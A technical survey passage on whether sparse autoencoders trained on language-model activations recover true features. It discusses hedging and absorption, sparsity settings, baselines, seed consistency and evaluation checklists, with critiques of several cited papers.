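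With two units instead of one, the network recovered both atoms in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even at the weaker penalty. The errors in these cases therefore come from the shortage of units, not the correlation. In the nested case, adding a second unit instead replaces hedging with absorption. Hedging changes a unit's encoder and decoder vectors in the same way, so it does not produce the gap between them that is a sign of absorption.

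Nobody can count the atoms in a language model, but Chanin and colleagues argue that there are more of them than units in even very wide autoencoders. To measure hedging, they trained an autoencoder, added 64 units and continued training both the enlarged autoencoder and a copy without the new units. If an old unit had been hedging, its decoder vector should lose its component along the missing atom when a new unit learns that atom. They measured how far the changes in the old decoder vectors lay along the new units' directions, and subtracted the value for 64 random directions.

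On Gemma-2-2B, this measure was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths, and it stayed above zero even with 65,536 units. Random directions may be too lenient a baseline, because the model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so any two learned changes may overlap more than random directions would. The trend with width is therefore better evidence than the nonzero values.

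In an example that is easier to interpret, a single unit added to an autoencoder with 8,192 units learned to fire on style sheets in web pages. The old unit that lost the most in the new unit's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

### Balancing absorption against hedging

Other researchers had already proposed matryoshka autoencoders to counter absorption. These networks order their units and sum several reconstruction losses, one for the first few units alone, one for a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full width. The early units must also reconstruct the data by themselves, so they cannot leave gaps for later units to fill. But a small group trained this way is a narrow autoencoder and therefore hedges.

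When a parent atom has children, hedging adds the children's directions to the parent's encoder vector, and absorption subtracts them. Chanin and colleagues therefore multiply each nested loss by a weight β so that the two effects can cancel.

The experiment tested this with a single parent atom, present in 25% of samples, and three children, each present in 15% of the parent's samples. The inner group contained only the parent's unit. The network absorbed at β = 0, hedged when the inner loss dominated completely, and stayed close to the true atoms at β = 0.25. Every run started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that balanced weights keep the network near the atoms, but not that they would bring it there from another starting point.

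The balance fails when children differ in frequency. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's samples, the best single weight was about 0.17. The parent's unit still picked up a little of the most common child and showed slight absorption into the rarest. Chanin and colleagues suggest giving each unit its own weight, but they have not tried it.

They trained networks on Gemma-2-2B with five nested groups, from 128 to 32,768 units, and weighted each group's loss at a fixed fraction of the next larger group's weight. A fraction of about 0.75 did better than both an ordinary autoencoder and a standard matryoshka one on three measures: how well single units classify concepts, how often concepts split across units, and whether switching off one concept's units leaves other concepts intact. Higher fractions did better on a fourth measure, the removal of unwanted correlations,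 a difference they could not explain. None of these measures shows whether the units match atoms.

### A limit on active units that does not fit

An earlier section worked through K = 1 with two perpendicular atoms and found that descent turns a unit towards the atom that the limit shuts out. *Sparse but Wrong* extends this to any number of perpendicular atoms and any K. If some samples contain more than K atoms, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error for a tied TopK network without biases. Tilting unit i by a small angle ε towards atom j changes the loss at the rate

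−2 P(D) E[xᵢxⱼ | D],

where D is the event that unit i fires while atom j is present but shut out. Both coefficients are positive, so the loss falls.

Ordinary TopK applies its limit to every sample, so K has to be large enough for the sample with the most active atoms. Sparser samples then have more active units than they need, and rotated solutions can appear. BatchTopK shares the limit across a batch, so the number of active units can vary with the number of atoms in each sample. Most of the experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* use BatchTopK.

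In the smallest of these experiments, five perpendicular atoms each occurred in 40% of samples, so each sample contained two on average. Atom 1 was correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. With an average of two active units, the network recovered all the atoms. With an average of 1.8, even when the network started from the true solution, the units for the other four atoms each picked up some of atom 1, with the same sign as the correlation. Below 1.7, the units hardly resembled the atoms.

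The theorem does not predict this pattern. Because coefficients are never negative, it gives a positive tilt for every pair of atoms, whatever their correlation. This contradicts a remark after the proof that the tilt becomes negative for negatively correlated atoms. The runs also showed no mixing when the correlation was zero. They probably differ from the theorem because of the trained offset, which the theorem leaves out. As in the one-unit network, the offset supplies the average of whatever the units miss, so each unit learns only the difference between samples with and without its atom.

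A larger experiment used 50 perpendicular atoms in 100 dimensions, with frequencies falling from 0.345 to 0.05. *Sparse but Wrong* reports an average of 11 active atoms per sample, although these frequencies add up to 9.9.

| Active units per sample | What the 50 units learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | every unit mixes atoms, those for common atoms most of all |
| 11 | every atom recovered |
| 18 | many atoms recovered, other units mixed |

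With five active units, the trained network had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary under the same limit had 4.88. This undermines the common practice of comparing autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active units and preferring the lower curve. When too few units are allowed to be active, that comparison favors a network that mixes atoms over the true dictionary.

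When the atoms are unknown, *Sparse but Wrong* suggests measuring the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder vectors. Units that share pieces of the same atoms point in more similar directions, so the average should rise when K is wrong. On the synthetic data, it was lowest at the true K, and at roughly the true K when the 50 atoms were squeezed into 40 dimensions. But a low value does not prove recovery, because any set of perpendicular vectors scores zero, even if none of them matches an atom, and random directions in 2,304 dimensions would average only about 0.017.

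For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the measure rose sharply when K fell below about 200. Classifying concepts from a few units also worked best near 200. Most of the public autoencoders surveyed had fewer than 100 active units, which would mean that most mix atoms. On one layer of Gemma, the measure was nearly flat over a wide range above about 200, so it can rule out values of K that are too low but can't pick an exact one.

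Starting with K too high and lowering it during training is safer than starting too low. When *Sparse but Wrong* lowered K from 20 to 11, the network recovered the atoms. When it raised K from 2 to 11, many units stayed wrong, probably because the mixed solution had become a local minimum. JumpReLU networks with a particular sparsity penalty settled near 11 active units over a wide range of penalty strengths without a schedule. An automatic search for the K with the lowest average cosine worked on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

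### Atoms of unequal frequency and strength

When there are fewer units than atoms, which atoms get a unit depends on their frequency and strength. Giving a perpendicular atom its own unit lowers the squared error by the atom's frequency times its mean squared coefficient. The error falls more for an atom in 1% of samples with strength 3 (0.09) than for an atom in 5% of samples with strength 1 (0.05). *Sparse but Wrong* trained 25 units on its 50 atoms, expecting them to learn the 25 most common ones. The results were best near 7.6 active units, which by the paper's count is the average number of those 25 atoms in a sample. Even then, the units mixed in some of the atoms that had no unit, as hedging predicts.

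Rare atoms can also go missing when there are plenty of units. This happened in Chen and colleagues' runs with unequal frequencies, though groups of units with different targets recovered a good part of the rare atoms. Unequal strength did not cause this problem in their tests.

Differences in strength do cause problems when all units share a threshold. On Gemma-2-2B, *Sparse but Wrong* compared how strongly decoder vectors project onto typical inputs at several values of K. Most projections were closer to zero at K = 750 than at K = 200, which suggests cleaner units, but a separate group had projections above 10. The suggested explanation is that K was too low for some units and too high for others. This would also explain why JumpReLU, which trains a threshold for each unit, classified concepts much better than BatchTopK at high K. Neither explanation is certain, because the true atoms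 are unknown.

### Fewer units than dimensions and no off state

Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, prove that in one setting a network with fewer units than atoms learns none of the atoms exactly. Their data are sparse vectors with d independent entries, each Gaussian with probability f and zero otherwise. In the terms used here, the atoms are the d perpendicular coordinate axes, and the codes are signed. The network has M < d units, each outputting only the sign of its input, and an untied linear decoder.

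Training alternates between solving for the best decoder and taking a gradient step on the encoder, whose rows keep length 1. As d grows with M/d and f fixed, the encoder follows the same path as it would on ordinary Gaussian data with no zeros at all. Its singular vectors stay where the random start put them, and its singular values all approach 1. The result is a set of perpendicular directions unrelated to the atoms. Its error per coordinate is

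1 − (2/π)(M/d),

which does not depend on f.

The proof treats a sparse Gaussian vector as an ordinary Gaussian vector multiplied by a random mask of zeros and ones. A randomly chosen encoder row spreads over all d coordinates, so its input sums many active entries, and replacing the mask by its average changes almost nothing. The theorem covers a fixed span of training time as d grows, so it does not rule out finding the atoms with much longer training.

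The loss gives little reason to expect the network to recover the true atoms. Kögler and colleagues compare the random directions with a network whose units match M of the atoms. The matching network has an error of 1 − (M/d)(E|x|)², where x is one entry of the data, scaled to variance 1. For sparse Gaussian data with M/d = ½ and f = 0.1, the error is 0.97 for the matching network and 0.68 for the random directions.

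Other distributions do not help while the data are sparse. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (E|x|)² is at most f, so the true atoms can outperform random directions only if each atom is present in more than 2/π, or about 64%, of samples. In simulations by Kögler and colleagues, gradient descent finds random directions when f is low and the atoms when f is high, whereas recovery theorems need it to find the atoms when the data are sparse.

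The sign activation is the main reason the autoencoder does not learn the atoms. A sign unit always outputs +1 or −1, so it cannot output zero when its atom is absent, as ReLU and TopK units can. The theorem also covers data in which the number of active atoms grows in proportion to d, which is more than the recovery theorems allow. It therefore does not contradict them, but it shows that sparse data alone are not enough for an autoencoder to learn the atoms.

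Kögler and colleagues prove that adding a suitable nonlinear function after the decoder lowers the error, and that a deeper decoder lowers it further. The function improves compression but does not help recover the features. It acts on each output coordinate separately, which works because the atoms are the coordinate axes. If the dictionary were unknown, we would not know which coordinates to apply it in.

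An encoder can score well on standard evaluations without learning anything about the atoms. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of these evaluations.

### Failures and their signs

| Assumption | What training learns when it fails | Visible sign | Remedy, and what the tests show |
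|---|---|---|---|
| Any two atoms rarely occur together | Units lean towards companion atoms | Recovery falls as co-occurrence rises in synthetic data | One unit per atom and the right K recovered correlated, perpendicular atoms |
| No atom implies another | The child's unit also writes the parent; the parent's unit goes silent | Encoder and decoder vectors differ; a unit misses some clear cases | Weighted nested losses; nearly exact for equally common children in synthetic data |
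| At least one unit per atom | Units add or subtract a share of correlated atoms | Old decoder vectors change when new units join | More units; recovered both atoms in a two-atom test |
| K is not below the number of atoms present | Every unit mixes atoms | Decoder vectors become more similar; lower error than the true dictionary | Start with K high and lower it; worked in synthetic data |
| K is not above that number | Some units mix atoms | Decoder vectors become more similar | Lower K |
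| Atoms are about equally common | Rare atoms get no unit | Missing rare atoms in synthetic data | Groups of units with different target frequencies; partial recovery |
| One threshold suits all units | Some units fire too often and others too rarely | A separate group of very large projections | A threshold for each unit; better classification, no test against known atoms |
| Units can be silent, and few atoms are active | Random perpendicular directions | The same error as on Gaussian data | None for recovery; a nonlinear decoder lowers the error |

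## Testing recovery in experiments

Most of the failures above can be detected only by someone who knows the atoms. Tests of recovery guarantees therefore start with synthetic data, where the experimenter chooses the atoms. Nobody knows the atoms in a language model, so recovery there can only be measured indirectly.

### A test with known atoms

1. Draw n atoms, for example as random directions in d dimensions, and compute their coherence.
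2. Draw codes and form the samples y = Ax.
3. Train the autoencoder on the samples.
4. Compare every learned weight vector with every atom.
5. Repeat the comparison with random vectors in place of the learned ones.

The codes should meet the theorem's conditions in one run and break a single condition in the next. To study unequal frequencies, Chen and colleagues built a fraction α of their samples from only half of the atoms and the rest from all of them. Atoms in the other half then occur (1 − α)/(1 + α) times as often as those in the first, so α = 0.54 gives a ratio of about 0.3. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gave each atom its own random frequency between about three in a million and 6%, spread evenly on a log scale. A few atoms are then common and most are rare, as seems to be the case in language models.

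### Maximum cosine similarity and the recovery rate

The maximum cosine similarity of a unit is its cosine with the atom it matches best:

MCS(j) = maxᵢ ⟨Wⱼ, Aᵢ⟩/‖Wⱼ‖.

The feature recovery rate is the share of atoms that have at least one unit whose cosine with the atom is τ or more. With 2,048 units and 256 atoms, this rate can be 100% while 1,792 units match no atom. The share of units that match an atom matters just as much, because someone interpreting a language model picks a unit and wants to know what it means.

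Chen and colleagues derive the threshold from the atoms. If θ is the smallest angle between two atoms, then

τ = cos(θ/3).

If θ is the smallest angle between any two atoms, a unit within θ/3 of one atom is at least 2θ/3 from all the others, so it can match only one. For 256 random atoms in 48 dimensions, the reported threshold is τ = 0.946, an angle of 18.9°. The closest two atoms are therefore about 57° apart, with an inner product of 0.55. The same rule gives 0.866 for perpendicular atoms and 0.766 for the triangle. Because the threshold is lower when the atoms are farther apart, recovery rates from different dictionaries are not directly comparable.

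The recovery rate formula in their appendix also takes the absolute value of the cosine, which is a mistake for nonnegative codes. In the triangle example, weights of −√2A have zero loss on one-atom samples although every unit points away from its atom. The formula counts all three atoms as found, but if the cosine keeps its sign, the best value for any atom is 0.5 and the recovery rate is zero.

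### What random units would score

The cosine between a random direction and a fixed atom has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For a value t well above that,

P(cosine ≥ t) ≈ (1 − t²)^((d−1)/2) / (t√(2πd)).

If a single random unit's match with an atom exceeds t with probability p, the best match among M random units exceeds t half the time when Mp is about 0.7. Solving for t gives the typical chance level.

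| Setting | d | M | Best match of random units with an atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 synthetic atoms | 48 | 2,048 | 0.47 |
| 3,200 synthetic atoms | 100 | 3,200 | 0.34 |
| Autoencoder on Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | about 66,000 | 0.11 |
| Autoencoder on Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.07 |

An average best match of 0.5 is thus close to chance in 48 dimensions and far above it in 1,536. The threshold also matters. In the 48-dimensional setting, random units would match about 23% of the atoms at τ = 0.5, but the expected number of chance matches at τ = 0.946 is around 10⁻¹⁹.

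Random directions are a weak baseline, however. A unit that copies one training sample with three equally strong, nearly perpendicular atoms has a cosine of about 0.58 with each of them. A network that has memorised samples would therefore score above the chance level in 48 dimensions without separating any atoms, so randomly chosen samples make a useful second baseline.

### Low error without recovery

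Trained networks can reconstruct well without finding the atoms, as the opening example from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed. The networks in that example matched the data, with one unit per atom and about 20 active units per sample, so a wrong width or sparsity setting can't explain the failure.

When all atoms were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK learned features with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 atoms, but it explained about 67% of the variance. When frequencies varied, all four kinds of network explained about 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the atoms and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Explained variance therefore could not be used to tell which network had found more atoms.

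This result is also a reason not to rely on one synthetic setting, because BatchTopK did as well as TopK in Tang and colleagues' benchmark, where the atoms overlapped much less.

Even the 99.9% figure covers only the atoms, not the codes. When a sample contains 20 atoms in 100 dimensions, the interference at each unit has a standard deviation of about 0.45. If all coefficients are 1 and the encoder's rows equal the atoms, only about seven of the 20 units that TopK selects belong to atoms in the sample. A test should therefore score the codes separately. Precision is the share of a unit's activations on which its atom is present, and recall is the share of the atom's occurrences on which the unit fires.

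Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger benchmark for testing recovery. It supplies the true codes and atoms, which overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. They report that it reproduces several behaviours of autoencoders on language models, including good reconstruction despite poor units and a trade-off between precision and recall that depends on the number of active units.

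The experiments also revealed a new failure in matching pursuit autoencoders. These choose units one at a time and subtract each unit's contribution before choosing the next, so they compute better codes than a single pass does. This let the networks fit the noise that overlapping atoms create, which improved the reconstruction, but they did not learn the true atoms. A stronger encoder can therefore make reconstruction error an even less reliable sign of recovery.

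A second preprint, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), uses the same data to test the metrics themselves. It trains 35 networks with 4,096 units each on data with 16,384 atoms, covering five architectures and seven sparsity levels from 15 to 45 active units. It then adds networks whose quality is known in advance:

- a network with random weights;
- a random network with its thresholds adjusted so that about 25 units fire;
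- a trained network with its decoder vectors shuffled among the units;
- an oracle with 4,096 true atoms as its decoder and an encoder that returns their exact coefficients.

A useful metric should rank the oracle first and the damaged networks last. The shuffled network's decoder contains the same set of vectors as before, so its feature recovery rate, which is computed from the decoder, does not change. But each unit's activation now multiplies another unit's direction, so the reconstruction is useless. Only a score that links activations to directions can detect this damage.

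The design assumes that the trained networks learn roughly the first 4,096 atoms, but the hedging experiments suggest that their units would also mix in parts of the other 12,288.

### Random dictionaries on a language model

When the true atoms are unknown, researchers can still test whether a trained dictionary scores better than one that cannot have learned much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained autoencoders with 73,728 units on 500 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept the decoder vectors fixed at their random starting values, and the second kept the encoder vectors fixed instead. The third, called soft-frozen, let the decoder vectors move but required each to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

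| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions of units predict their activations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying concepts from a few units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model's answers by editing units | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen network could hardly have recovered the atoms. If its decoder vectors start in uniformly random directions, the one closest to a given atom is typically 85° away (a cosine of 0.09). It can turn by at most 37° under the constraint, so it stays at least 48° from the atom (a cosine of at most 0.67). Starting vectors drawn to match the data's covariance would begin closer to the directions in which the activations vary most, so this bound would be looser for them.

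The experiment shows that a high score on these four metrics is weak evidence of recovery. Fully trained networks may still have found many atoms that the metrics fail to detect. Most comparisons across sparsity levels used one seed, but those at 160 active units used three.

### Agreement between random seeds

If training finds the atoms, two runs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on three language models, two datasets, and several layers and architectures. Autoencoders with 131,000 units, trained on one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a universal list of the features the model uses.

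The 70% of atoms that did not reappear across runs could still be correct. Suppose the model had about 440,000 atoms, and each run perfectly matched a random 131,000 of them. About 30% of the atoms in one run would then reappear in the other. Real training favours common and strong atoms, so the choice would not be random, but two networks with too few units can disagree simply because each learns a different subset of the atoms.

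Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that they recovered the atoms. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time on the same data, and they are generally not the atoms. Two runs that both reach the absorbing solution will also agree. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU networks with an ℓ1 penalty more stable across runs than TopK networks, even at equal sparsity, but in Tang and colleagues' benchmark, where the atoms are known, TopK found most of them and ReLU found none.

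A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), explains part of the disagreement. It estimated, for each feature, the probability that a similar one appears in an independently trained network. Stable features, those likely to reappear, carried most of the signal that mattered for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable features contributed little individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

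Their synthetic model shows how an unstable feature can still reflect something real. Suppose a concept occupies a plane instead of a single direction, and its samples spread evenly around a circle. One run may place four units at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and another may place them at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. No unit in one run has a cosine above 0.71 with a unit in the other, although both sets span the same plane. Comparing the planes would reveal this agreement, but comparing single vectors would miss it. This qualifies Paulo and Belrose's result but doesn't overturn it, because a researcher who reads individual units still gets a different list from each seed.

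### The tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B

Chen and colleagues tested Group Bias Adaptation on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders with about 66,000 JumpReLU units on the 1,536-dimensional output of the feedforward blocks at layers 2, 13 and 26. They used about 100 million tokens of text from GitHub and another 100 million from Wikipedia.

The baselines were TopK and the ℓ1 penalty, each over the range of settings mentioned earlier, and bias adaptation with a single target frequency between 0.003 and 0.1. The plots show each method's reconstruction loss against the average share of active units, and a lower loss at a given share is better. They cover GitHub at all three layers and Wikipedia at layer 26.

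At the same share of active units, Group Bias Adaptation roughly matched TopK and had a lower loss than the ℓ1 penalty and the single-target version. Chen and colleagues present these results as curves, without tables of values. They also report that Group Bias Adaptation clearly outperformed TopK when they counted active units before TopK's selection. That count includes units that TopK then sets to zero, so the relevant comparison is the one after selection, where the two methods perform about the same.

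The tie depends on the activation function. With ordinary ReLU, the negative biases shrink the outputs, so more units have to fire to compensate and the trade-off gets worse. TopK and ℓ1 gave nearly the same results with either activation function.

They then varied the group settings. Of these, the highest target frequency mattered most. The loss was higher at 0.05, and they recommend 0.1 to 0.5. Results changed little once there were at least ten groups.

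To test consistency, they trained three networks with different seeds on GitHub data at layer 26. A unit in the first network counted as consistent if both other networks had a unit whose cosine similarity to it was above a threshold, which they varied from 0.6 to 0.9. These thresholds are far above the chance level of 0.11 for random directions. But, as in the hedging tests, random directions may be too lenient a baseline for a language model.

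They measured only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of units, about 200 or 33 out of 66,000. They ranked units in two ways, by largest activation and by how many standard deviations that activation lay above the unit's mean. Group Bias Adaptation was more consistent than TopK. The ℓ1 network was more consistent than Group Bias Adaptation in three of the four cases, and less consistent only among the 33 units with the largest activations. The paper's opening summary, that the method learns more consistent features than the benchmarks, is therefore true for TopK but mostly false for ℓ1.

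Selecting the strongest units also makes agreement more likely, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features carry most of the signal. The measurement provides little evidence about the remaining 99.7% of units.

The experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B show that the method compresses the activations about as well as TopK and that its strongest units are more repeatable. Because the model's true atoms are unknown, the experiments do not measure whether any unit points along an atom, so they cannot confirm the recovery theorem. The evidence for the theorem comes from the simulations on frequency and width described earlier.

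### Units that match an atom but never fire

A unit's decoder vector can match an atom even if the unit never responds to that atom. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) tests for this in a small model with known atoms. Bal is an independent researcher, and the paper lists no journal or conference, so it should be treated as unreviewed. The code is public.

The model compresses 32 sparse inputs into 8 dimensions. It dropped ten of them and represented the other 22, whose directions serve as the atoms. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 units on its activations, matched each atom to the unit with the highest cosine regardless of sign, and counted it as recovered at 0.90 or more. Each matched pair then went through two interventions:

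- **Ablation.** Present the atom alone, set the matched unit to zero, and compare the drop in the model's output for that atom with the average change in its other outputs.
- **Steering.** Present inputs without the atom, force the unit on, and measure the rise in the same way.

With K = 4, the autoencoder recovered all 22 atoms, and the median ablation changed the right output 169 times as much as the others. But for two atoms, the matched unit never fired in 500 samples that contained the atom. With K = 13, this happened for 17 atoms.

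The abstract incorrectly describes those 17 as up to 77% of the features that pass the recovery threshold. The 22 pairs include matches below 0.90, and Bal names only one of the 17 as above 0.90. In the comparison of methods, networks with K = 13 recovered only 11% of the atoms on average.

That 11% is also the chance level. In 8 dimensions, a random direction has an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with a given atom with probability 0.00094. Among 128 random directions, at least one meets this threshold for about 11% of atoms. The degraded network therefore matched the atoms no better than random directions would, and its units' failure to respond is unsurprising.

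Bal later repeated the audit with fully deterministic computation.

| | K = 4 | K = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms matched at 0.90 or more | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matched units that never fire | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation effect relative to other outputs | 134 | 68 |

Bal attributes the changed counts to training that converged to different weights. Recovery for the same K jumped from 11% to 82%, and the rerun used one seed per network, so the rates are uncertain.

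The five silent matches have a clearer cause. Each involves a pair of atoms that point in almost exactly opposite directions. One unit points along one of the atoms and fires for it. Because the matching ignores sign, the same unit is also matched to the opposite atom, with an absolute cosine of up to 0.9998, although the encoder can never activate it for that atom. A signed cosine would have exposed all five without any intervention.

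Forcing such a unit to a negative value steered the output for the opposite atom, with an effect 143 to 310 times as large as on other outputs. The encoder cannot produce negative values, so a unit can be useful for steering an atom's output even if it cannot be used to monitor that atom. Bal does not report which other units fire for the opposite atoms. Another of the 128 units may point the right way with a slightly lower cosine, in which case the network recovered the atom but the matching picked the wrong unit.

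Bal also tried the audit on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, with 83 hand-written concepts and eight positive and eight negative prompts for each. Bal used the difference between the average activations on the two sets in place of the unknown atom and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and for one of them the matched unit never fired, a rate of 14% with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 58%. One unit was the best match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests that the difference directions share a large common component or that the unit mixes concepts.

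### False discoveries and knockoffs

A researcher who tests thousands of units against a concept will find some that appear related by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method called knockoffs to limit the expected share of such false discoveries. This is another single-author paper that names no venue.

Enkhbayar used 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative and an autoencoder with 32,768 units on Pythia-70M, keeping the 512 units with the highest average activation. For each of these, the method generated an artificial copy that had the same correlations with the other units but no link of its own to the labels. A classifier then took the units and their copies as inputs, and each unit's score was the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient.

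A unit unrelated to the label is equally likely to score above its copy (positive) or below it (negative). The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones arose by chance. With a target of 10% false discoveries, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 units passed. For that many, the rule allows at most 11 units below −0.158.

Enkhbayar concludes from this that about 25% of the units carry real signal and 75% do not. The method limits the number of wrongly selected units to about 13 of the 129 on average, but it gives no guarantee about the 383 it left out, some of which may have effects too weak to detect. The guarantee also assumes that the copies reproduce the distribution of the activations, but Enkhbayar draws them from a Gaussian, while a sparse unit is exactly zero on many inputs.

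Here, a "real" unit is one that is related to sentiment after accounting for the other units. A unit that perfectly matches the atom for "footprint" would probably fail this test, while a unit that mixes two emotional concepts could pass. One selected unit fired on 74% of inputs, so it was far from sparse. Knockoffs can control errors in claims that certain units predict a label, but this is different from claiming that those units recover the underlying features.

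### Judging a claimed recovery

1. Find out whether the claim concerns atoms, supports or exact codes, and check whether the data meet the conditions of the theorem it cites.
2. If the atoms are known, compute signed cosines for both encoder and decoder vectors. Report the threshold, the share of atoms that have a unit, and the share of units that have an atom.
3. Run the same matching on random directions with the covariance of the data, and on randomly chosen samples. The number of matches they produce, divided by the number the trained units produce, estimates the share of false matches.
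4. Measure precision and recall for each matched unit on samples with and without its atom.
5. Repeat with several seeds, and include all units in the comparison. Where single vectors disagree, compare the subspaces they span.
6. If the atoms are unknown, compare the network with one whose decoder is frozen at random, and test by intervention the units that someone intends to use. Passing these tests supports a claim that the units are useful or stable. It leaves open whether they are the atoms.
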